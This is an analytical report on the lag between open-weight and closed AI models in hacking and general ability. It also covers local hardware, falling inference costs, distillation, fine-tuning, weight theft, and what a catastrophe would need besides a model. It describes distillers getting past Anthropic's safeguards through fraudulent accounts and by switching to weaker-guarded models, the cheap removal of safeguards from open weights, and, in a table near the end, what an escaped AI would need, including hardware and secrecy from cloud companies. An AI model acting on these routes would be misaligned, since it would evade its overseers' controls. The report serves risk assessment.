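The second type of test was a cyber range, a simulated network with deliberate weaknesses. In one range, "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to a corporate network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking even when it was released.

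Combining the short-task and range results, AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. The narrowing is also based on few models, and the two intervals overlap.

Open-weight models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either of Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28.

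Later that month, the two institutes tested Kimi K3 together before Moonshot had published its weights. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the range on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. On a benchmark of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses on the target. The best closed models achieved this for 20 of the flaws.

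Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier when Epoch AI placed it on an index of hacking ability in October, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Yet it had scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which put it above Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An open model's lead on one benchmark is therefore poor evidence that the lag has gone. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports a similar estimate from Lyptus Research, which used 291 tasks and found a lag of about 5.7 months.

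| Date | Source | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability, average | 3 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | 4 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
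| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |

### Reasons to adjust the figures

All of these lags start from the day a closed model became available to the public, or at least to testers, so they leave out the part of the developer's head start that came before release. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, and they estimate that Anthropic waited about 114 days between finishing Mythos and releasing Fable. A developer who used that time to find and fix software flaws could have gained a good deal more than the table suggests.

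Weakness on long tasks is another reason to think the lag is larger than it appears on short tests. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the cyber range as far as step 11, then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep to a long plan. If the problem was keeping to the plan, better software around the model might get it past that step, and the real lag would be smaller than it appears on the range.

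AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to draw out their full ability. Such effort can matter a lot. In the Lyptus study, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex handled tasks that take a person 3.1 hours when it could use two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with ten million.

Giving each model the same number of tokens also favors the expensive models. For $85, an attacker could buy one run of Opus 4.6 on the range or, at the July prices, about 70 runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Extra runs help a model that sometimes succeeds, though not one that always gets stuck at the same place. If Kimi K3's true success rate on the range is one in ten, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65 percent chance of at least one success. The model's average of 17 steps understates this risk.

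CAISI measured the hacking ability of the newest closed models with their outer safeguards, such as filters on requests, switched off. Ordinary customers get these models with the filters on, so for a malicious user, an open-weight model that is six months behind may already be the most useful one available.

### Lag in time and lag in ability

A steady lag in months does not mean a steady gap in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the research group METR, which measures how long a task a model can complete by the time a person would need for it. If the lag is *L* months and the task length for closed models doubles every *D* months, then closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

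2^(*L* / *D*)

Mozilla finds a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months, which gives a factor of 1.74. If progress at closed developers became twice as fast and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the factor would be about 3.

Something like this happened in hacking in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on an index of about fifteen benchmarks. GLM-5.2 came out two months later, and AISI and CAISI both correctly reported that it matched a closed model from February on their short hacking tests. But in CAISI's results on the Chrome benchmark, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. Matching an open model to an earlier closed one doesn't reveal a jump by the best closed models until an open model has made the same jump. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models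 & cyber risks?*, judged that GLM-5.3 had done so by October, within about half a year.

The lag in time is how long defenders have to prepare, and the gap in ability is how much better their tools are in the meantime. Neither is easy to forecast. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models caught up with the first leading closed model of each era in half the time it took in the era before. In the latest era this took about five or six months. But the gap reopened each time a new kind of model appeared.

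Extrapolating a shrinking lag to zero is riskier still. Dborin (2026) did this in June with one popular index in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, whose title gives the date the projected lag reached zero. He didn't believe the projection, since the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index.

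### What is known about biology

None of these figures measures how far open-weight models trail in the skills that would help someone make a biological weapon, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its hacking results. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and it answered more of them, and in more detail, than American models did. But CAISI checked only whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were right.

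Open-weight models hardly lag in general science knowledge. On olympiad-style problems in physics, chemistry and biology, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 percent, slightly more than Opus 4.6. These tests are of limited use, though, because they don't measure practical help. The closest measure of that may be a test from September 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in which models had to reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months. Someone who needs help with a failed experiment may also have to show the model what is on the bench, but assembling furniture is not much like growing cells.

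OpenAI's o3, which beat most experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, allows a rough estimate of the lag in virology skill. It came out in April 2025 and scores 147.3 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, scores 148.2. If virology skill tracks general ability, anyone has been able to download a model as good as o3 at this work since early 2026, nine months after o3's release. That assumption could easily be wrong in either direction, but it would not be hard to test because Kimi K2.5's weights are public.

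## What can be run on consumer hardware

Anyone can download the Chinese model GLM-5.2, but very few people can run it at home at a useful speed, because its weights take up far more memory than a home computer has. People can therefore download a model with a dangerous ability some time before they can run it on hardware they already own. Until then, most users depend on a company that rents out the hardware, and a regulator can find that company.

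### How much memory a model needs

Home users mostly run models on graphics cards, which manufacturers designed for video games but which also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. Each card has its own fast memory, and a model runs best when all its weights fit there. The space they take depends on the number of parameters, which are the individual numbers in the weights, and on how precisely the computer stores each one:

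memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 32 billion parameters takes 64 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits reduces that to 16 GB, which fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a 32 GB gaming card that cost under $2,500 in 2025.

The best open-weight models are much too large for a single consumer graphics card. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported in April that the top three all had a trillion parameters or more. Stored at 4 bits each, a trillion parameters take up 500 GB, which requires sixteen 32 GB cards.

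A model also needs working memory. Epoch AI allows about 2 GB for other software and about 7 GB for a cache of intermediate results, which lets the model handle 8,000 tokens of text without recomputing everything at each step. That leaves about 23 GB on an RTX 5090, enough for roughly 40 billion parameters. The older RTX 4090, with 24 GB in total, can hold about 27 billion. Longer texts need a larger cache: at 20,000 tokens, which some models use to reason through a single answer, it grows to about 16 GB, and the limit on the RTX 5090 falls to about 25 billion parameters unless the user compresses the cache.

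Sixteen RTX 5090s would have cost up to $40,000 in 2025, not including the computers to hold them. They may well cost more now. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) finds that memory is now the largest part of an AI chip's cost, and assumes that computing power per dollar will improve by only 10 to 25 percent a year.

For occasional use, paying a company by the token is far cheaper than buying hardware to run a model. At July 2026 prices, a full attempt at AISI's simulated corporate network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so $40,000 would have paid for more than 30,000 attempts.

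### Fitting a large model into a small machine

Storing the numbers even less precisely saves more memory. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters and would take 142 GB at 4 bits, too much for the largest MacBook Pro, which has 128 GB. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) describes an 81 GB version, made by a volunteer who stored most of the parameters at about 2 bits and the most sensitive ones at 8. Storing a model at 4 bits typically lowers its score on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability by one to three points, and the 2-bit mixture lowers it slightly more.

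Most large models now use a design called mixture of experts. An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into small groups, called experts, and uses only a few of these groups for each token. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token.

This makes the model faster, because the computer has to read the active parameters from memory for every token it writes:

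tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ bytes read per token

A MacBook Pro from late 2024 can read 546 GB per second from memory. Running a dense model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, requires reading about 40 GB for every token, so the laptop can generate at most 14 tokens per second, and in practice generates 8 to 12. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion per token, so it runs faster on the same laptop, at 40 to 60 tokens per second.

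The design still requires enough memory to hold all the experts, since any of them may be needed for the next token, but those not in use can be kept in slower, cheaper memory. *AI On Your Gaming PC* (Williams, 2026) describes a program that runs a 125-billion-parameter model on a gaming computer. The model has 24,576 experts and needs only ten of them for each token.

In *Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090* (2026), Axel Labs ran a model with 748 billion parameters, stored in 510 GB, at 79 tokens per second with a single gaming card. The title names only the card, but the machine also had a server processor and used about 500 GB of ordinary memory. Few homes have such a machine, but a private buyer could assemble one without renting from a data center.

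*Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) reports on software that can run a 1.5-terabyte model with only 25 GB of memory, but slowly. How much the slowness matters depends on the danger. Someone with a failed virology experiment can wait overnight for advice, while an AI agent that has to take thousands of steps through a network needs a faster machine.

### How far one gaming card lags

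In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how far the best models that fit on one gaming card trailed the best models of any kind. It counted a model as fitting if all its weights fit in the card's memory at 4 bits, with a limit of 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion once the RTX 5090 came out. It then fitted one trend line to the best small models and another to the leading models, and averaged the gap between the lines in months.

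| Benchmark | What it measures | Average lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Combined score on several tests | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers people prefer | 12.4 |

OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024. Seven months later, EXAONE 4.0 32B, an LG model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card (the RTX 5090), scored 74 percent.

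Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. Consistent with this, the lag is longest on LM Arena, where users ask their own questions. But Epoch AI also left out methods for running models too big for the graphics card, and including them would have shortened the lag a little.

Epoch AI lists no newer version of the study, but other test results allow a rough check. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (April 2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B, with 27 billion parameters, matched GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. GPT-5 had come out eight months before the report.

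Its successor, Qwen 3.8 27B, followed in August. Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that it scored one point less than GLM-5.2, a model with 753 billion parameters. As of early June, only two companies had ever had a model score above 50 on that index, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model released about 3.4 months earlier, in early March. If Qwen 3.8 27B was roughly as good as GPT-5.4, models that run on one gaming card were a little over five months behind closed models in August.

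That lag has probably grown since. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranked only one model of similar size above Qwen 3.8 27B in late 2026, by 306 points to 303. Because models of this size had improved almost not at all since August, the lag had reached about nine months by December, which is still within the range that Epoch AI found in 2025, at least for benchmark scores.

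Harder tests suggest that the true lag is longer. In the summer, DeepSeek's updated V4 Pro scored about six points below GPT-5.6 Sol and one point above Qwen 3.8 27B. After Artificial Analysis changed the index and added a benchmark with a private test set, V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.6 Sol by 11 points. This is only indirect evidence, because V4 Pro is far too large for one card. But a small model that nearly matched V4 Pro on the older tests may also trail GPT-5.6 Sol by more on the new ones.

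Small models also store fewer facts. On a test of factual knowledge that penalizes made-up answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. Artificial Analysis attributes the lower score partly to the model's size and thinks extra reasoning cannot make up for it. Yet Qwen beat GPT-5 on agentic tasks, 55 to 46. Models that run on gaming cards may therefore become useful for hacking sooner than for work that depends on obscure laboratory knowledge, although a user could partly make up for the missing facts by giving the model documents to search.

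### The falling price of running a model

People who rent get a further benefit, since the price of running a model of fixed ability is falling quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run whole benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer. Prices per token alone would be misleading, because a model with cheap tokens may use a great many of them to reason. They then fitted the equation

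log(price) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ log(*s* / (1 − *s*)) + *β*₂*t*

where *s* is the share of questions the model answers correctly and *t* is time in years. Holding *s* fixed, the price changes by a factor of *e*^*β*₂ each year. Among the models that offered the best scores for their price, it fell to between a fifth and a tenth of its previous level each year. Across all models the fall was only about half as fast.

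To find out how much of this decline came from better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, because any company can host them and competition leaves little room for a markup. After they also removed the effect of cheaper hardware, prices still fell by a factor of about 3 a year.

That factor matters most for hardware already in people's homes. Lower markups don't help someone who already owns a card, and cheaper chips help only those who buy new ones. A threefold improvement each year would let the same machine do nine times as much work after two years at the same level of ability. The gain may be smaller for a card with little memory, since some of the improvement comes from mixture-of-experts models that need little computation but are too large to fit.

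The rate at which prices fall also varies with difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. If dangerous abilities behave like the highest band, they will become cheap soon after they appear. The evidence is weakest for programming, the benchmarked skill closest to hacking. Gundlach and colleagues had only 19 models for it and could not rule out that prices had stayed the same.

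Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives the same range, a 5- to 10-fold fall in cost each year. In one of its examples, solving 27 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total price fell only about threefold in those eight months, equivalent to fivefold a year. If costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when it first becomes possible would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later.

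Epoch AI thinks the fall in costs may slow. Models below a certain size probably cannot be good general agents, however well developers train them, and heavily distilled models tend to fail more easily on unfamiliar tasks. This minimum size would limit what gaming cards can run even more than what rented servers can.

### Rented hardware and owned hardware

Late in 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* listed only ten companies that sold access to the model, for as little as $0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Each can charge its customers, keep records of what they do, and close their accounts. A company that rents out bare hardware sees less of what its customers do, because they run their own software on it, but it still knows who is paying and for how many chips.

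People who run a model on a graphics card at home don't go through a cloud provider, and once they have downloaded the weights, they don't need an internet connection. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run models themselves, found that members valued being able to experiment without paying for each use and to set their own safety standards. They also acknowledged that central servers are often more efficient for heavy work. One member estimated that it would take six years of use to recover the price of Apple hardware.

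Most heavy use will therefore probably stay with providers for economic reasons, but someone planning an attack has a reason to pay extra for privacy. A single machine can do a fair amount of work. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Qwen 3.8 27B wrote only about 1.3 tokens for every 100 it read. At that ratio, a model making one of AISI's 100-million-token attempts would write about 1.3 million tokens. Axel Labs' machine could do that in under five hours, plus the time needed to read the rest. Running hundreds of agents at once would still require a data center.

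Rules for hosting companies are most useful between the time an ability appears in open-weight models and the time it can run on a single gaming card. In December 2026, open-weight models of any size trailed the best closed models by about three months, and models that fit on one gaming card trailed by about nine. For roughly six months, then, most people who wanted to use a newly released ability had to rent hardware, though a buyer with a machine like Axel Labs' could have used it immediately.

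After that interval, the number of people a regime must reach depends on how many own a suitable graphics card. The smallest models may be accessible to billions of people, as Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) says of open models that run on a personal computer, but billions of people do not own a $2,500 graphics card. Even if only one million people owned one, they would outnumber the companies on the list for Qwen 3.8 27B by 100,000 to one.

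*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) suggests that if cheap open models stay close behind the leaders, governments may need many actors to comply, or may have to build enforcement into hardware, which would take new technology and a good deal of political will. Enforcement built into new chips would not solve the problem quickly, because it would not affect computers already sold, which can run increasingly capable models. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the highest score on Artificial Analysis's index among models that a 128 GB MacBook Pro could run rose from 10 to 47, almost entirely because better models became available to download.

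## Getting a capability without training it from scratch: distillation, fine-tuning and theft

A group that wants an ability no published model has yet can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, fine-tune a published model to add the ability, or steal the weights of a model that already has it. Each of these costs far less than a full training run, though someone else must have paid for that run first.

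### Learning from a stronger model's answers

To distill a model, a developer sends a strong model (the teacher) many questions and tasks, saves the answers, and trains another model (the student) to predict those answers token by token. Companies routinely do this with their own models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also counts distillation as authorized when an open model's license permits it.

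In the original 2015 version of distillation, the student model learned from all the probabilities the teacher model gave to possible next words, for instance 70 percent for one word and 20 percent for another. Companies that sell access to a model do not reveal those probabilities, so an outsider's student learns only from the words the teacher outputs. Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, February 2026) therefore describes most of today's distillation as training on synthetic data.

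Some abilities survive the transfer much better than others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, with students of several sizes that learned from its answers:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (hard competition math) | MATH (easier competition math) | GPQA (difficult science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
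| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student still solves most of the easier math problems but does little better than guessing on the four-choice science questions. OpenAI's distilled "mini" models are also often worse at recalling facts, as small models generally are.

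The final step, training the student, is very cheap. Epoch AI estimates that the training data for the models distilled from R1 contained about 4 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so one pass through that data with the 32-billion-parameter student takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or $8,000 at GPT-4's price per FLOP. The cost was this low because the student started from Qwen2.5, an open-weight model that Alibaba had already used about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train, nearly as much as the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for R1.

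Epoch AI roughly guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broadly capable model several-fold. The reduction can be much greater for a narrow skill. On the MATH benchmark, pre-training compute fell by a factor of a hundred or more. This matters for misuse because an attacker may need only one skill.

A distilled model may also pick up dangerous abilities that nobody meant to teach it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes internal research in which distilled models could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when their training data contained little about either. The original model's safeguards did not carry over. Anthropic gives no figures for the size of the effect, so it is hard to know how much such a model would help.

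### How much open models owe to distillation

If the developers of open-weight models depend on answers from closed models, the few companies that sell those answers could lengthen the open-weight lag by guarding access more carefully. There was a long dispute in 2026 over whether they have that power.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic was attributing 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba alone. That month, three US security agencies called distillation "the core" of Chinese companies' AI strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. China's commerce ministry called the American claims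 "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

These figures don't measure how much the student models improved. Lambert estimated that the February exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, nearly all collected by Moonshot and MiniMax. He thought this much data could noticeably improve a model, since his own team had fine-tuned its open model Olmo 3 on 20 billion tokens. He considered DeepSeek's share, about 150,000 exchanges, negligible. At the same number of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's total would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, but outsiders don't know how much of that went into training.

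The main argument against distillation having a large effect is that reinforcement learning requires a model to make its own attempts at each task. Generating these attempts accounts for most of the cost, and a teacher's answers cannot replace them. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, concludes that distillation matters less as developers do more reinforcement learning, though it remains very useful when a model needs examples to start learning in a new field. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, also thinks Chinese developers would not lose much if they were cut off from distillation.

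The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how little outsiders can establish about how a model was trained. In July, the White House's science and technology chief accused Moonshot of training the model on Anthropic's Fable 5 (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that there was no evidence for this (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have made a difference.

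The next generation of models may soon provide better evidence. In October, Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent. If distillation is the core of the Chinese strategy, the open-weight lag should grow as a result. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by only 64 days when it came out in November, but Moonshot could have collected its data before the safeguards took effect.

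However, one company's safeguards are not enough to prevent distillation. Anthropic reports that Z.ai, which it calls Zhipu, gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because their safeguards were weaker. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best one to distill from, and that open-weight models, which nobody can cut off access to, may be easier to learn from.

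Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Distillation probably shortens the lag between open-weight developers and the leading labs, most of all in new fields, and stopping it would delay those developers but not halt their progress.

### Adding an ability to a published model

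Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's statement that both use the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". GLM-5.3 improved on ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in which a model must exploit flaws in ordinary programs, a browser component and the Linux operating system. GLM-5.2 solved 29 tasks and GLM-5.3 solved 105, with two hours allowed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 216. These are Z.ai's own figures, though Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models at hacking. Some of the gain may come from distillation, given the campaign that Anthropic described.

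Z.ai did not say what the post-training cost, but other developers have published figures. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that it spent $294,000 on chip time to turn its base model, V3, into R1. The base model cost about $5.6 million, so post-training added only about 5 percent. Neither figure includes salaries or failed experiments. For V3.2, released that December, DeepSeek reported spending more than 10 percent of the pre-training cost on post-training. Leading companies may spend far more. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 in 2025 showed about as much compute going into reinforcement learning as into pre-training.

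At the other extreme, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on 1,000 problems with worked answers from a Google model (*s1: Simple test-time scaling*, 2025). The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, which would cost about $20 at $3 per chip per hour. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition math. So little training can hardly have taught the model much mathematics. It probably helped the model make better use of what it had already learned.

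A group could add a substantial new ability to a $100 million open-weight model for $5 million to $10 million, if it spent the same share of the base model's cost as DeepSeek, 5 to 10 percent. A narrow skill that the base model nearly has already might cost much less. If the base model knows little about a subject, the group also has to find or buy the material to teach it.

### Making open weights safer

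Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove the safeguards its developer trained into it, so researchers have tried leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data before training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. To test the protection, they fine-tuned the models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, while earlier safeguards had rarely lasted more than a few dozen. Filtering did not reduce the models' other abilities.

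This is the most promising result so far, but the test was modest. Training a model of that size on 300 million tokens costs about $120 at GPT-4's price, so the experiment is weak evidence of how filtering would fare against an attacker with a real budget. Finding suitable text may be harder than paying for the compute. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question, for example through a search tool. Filtering also suits some subjects better than others, since a developer can leave out specialized virology and still have a useful product, but hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, which every developer wants its model to have.

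Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous malicious users could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the 120-billion-parameter version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They used reinforcement learning with access to a web browser for biology, and security exercises for hacking. These models still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, gpt-oss added at most a little to the capabilities already available from other open-weight models.

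Testing how dangerous a model can become with further training makes much more sense than testing whether the released model refuses. But the test can only use the post-training methods available at the time, and the weights stay public while those methods improve. Z.ai more than tripled its ExploitGym score in two months without changing the base model. A worst-case test of GLM-5.2 in June would have had to account for that later improvement.

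### Stealing the weights

Even the weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on a portable drive. The developer cannot simply lock the file away, because researchers need access to it and the servers that run the model for customers must load the weights into memory in usable form. A thief might break into those servers, trick or bribe an employee, or compromise a supplier.

Once a model's weights are stolen, the owner cannot get every copy back and could not issue a fix, as a software company can for a security flaw. In 2017, hackers published a tool for breaking into Windows that they had stolen from the US National Security Agency. Attackers linked to the Russian military used it that June in an attack that did about $10 billion of damage, even though Microsoft had issued a fix a month before the tool was published.

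Falling training costs could make theft more likely. As more companies become able to train a dangerous model, thieves have more targets, and a start-up cannot protect its weights as well as a large company can. Suppose each developer has a 2 percent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. With five developers, the chance of at least one theft is about 10 percent. With fifty, it is 64 percent, or 92 percent if weaker security raises each developer's risk to 5 percent.

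The known incidents partly support this argument. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that Mistral had shared with the customer. In both cases the leak came from someone outside the company that had trained the model.

More recently, criminals broke into Fireworks, a company that provides AI systems to more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports two incidents, the second of which began at an outside cloud provider. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reports that the intruders gained access to some customers' datasets and to incomplete model weights, and links the break-in to a trade in stolen access to AI models. That link suggests the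 thieves were more interested in using models for free than in stealing the models.

Large companies have had thefts too. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer for passing AI trade secrets to two Chinese companies. Those secrets concerned chips and data centers. None of these cases involved the complete weights of a leading closed model, but a government that stole such weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

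Timing weakens the argument about start-ups, because training costs take years to fall to a level they can afford, while open-weight models catch up with closed ones within months. By the time fifty companies can train a given model, thieves can probably download something as good. Theft from small developers would matter much more if governments stopped the release of open weights. Otherwise, the main concern is theft from the leading companies and their suppliers before open-weight models catch up. A spy agency that kept the weights to itself would add one capable actor, whereas a leak to the public could add millions.

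### How many more actors can obtain an ability

The cost of training a model is therefore a poor guide to how many people can get its abilities. In early 2025, a group with $300,000 could not have trained DeepSeek's base model, but it could have paid for the chip time to turn it into R1. With a few tens of thousands of dollars, the group could have distilled R1 into a smaller model. The count of actors for premise 1 also has to include everyone who can afford these cheaper steps.

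A small group can use distillation, fine-tuning or theft to get a capability comparable to the leaders' cheaply, but only after someone has paid for a strong model. A defense regime can still act on the companies that sell access to such models, publish them or store their weights. Once a model's weights are public, anyone with the skill and money for post-training can improve it.

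## What it takes besides a model to cause a catastrophe

Premise 2 is that once the model is cheap, nothing else needed for a catastrophe stays scarce. How true that is depends on the danger, because a hacker, someone making a biological weapon and an escaped AI need quite different things besides the model's weights.

| Needed besides the weights | Biological weapon | Cyberattack | Escaped AI |
|---|---|---|---|
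| Inference | Little more than a long conversation | Hours or days of agent work for each exploit | Constant, for every copy |
| Money | A laboratory and supplies | Mostly inference | Rent for hardware, unless the AI steals it |
| Skill | Practice in the laboratory | Planning a campaign, since the model can do much of the technical work | The AI's own |
| Materials | Biological materials, some of them regulated | Ordinary computers | Machines with enough fast memory for the model |
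| Time | Months | Days to months | Indefinite |
| Secrecy | From suppliers, colleagues and neighbors | From the victims' security staff | From cloud companies and the owners of hacked machines |

Of the things needed to cause a catastrophe, inference is getting cheaper fastest, and expert advice gets cheaper with it. Cheaper AI does much less to help anyone gain laboratory experience, obtain regulated materials or keep their work secret.

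### Biological weapons

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had far more money than most terrorists but still could not make a working biological weapon. By the early 1990s it had hundreds of millions of dollars, its own laboratories and several members with science degrees. It tried to produce botulinum toxin and anthrax, and in 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. No resulting case of the disease is known. Geneticists later matched the bacteria to a strain used to vaccinate animals. The cult had more success with a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, which it used to kill 13 people on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

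Some of these failures came from not knowing enough, and a good AI adviser might have prevented them. Others came from lack of practice. People who had learned biology in ordinary courses had to work with dangerous organisms in secret, and nobody with experience of such weapons could correct them. How much cheap AI adds to the danger depends on how far advice can replace practice.

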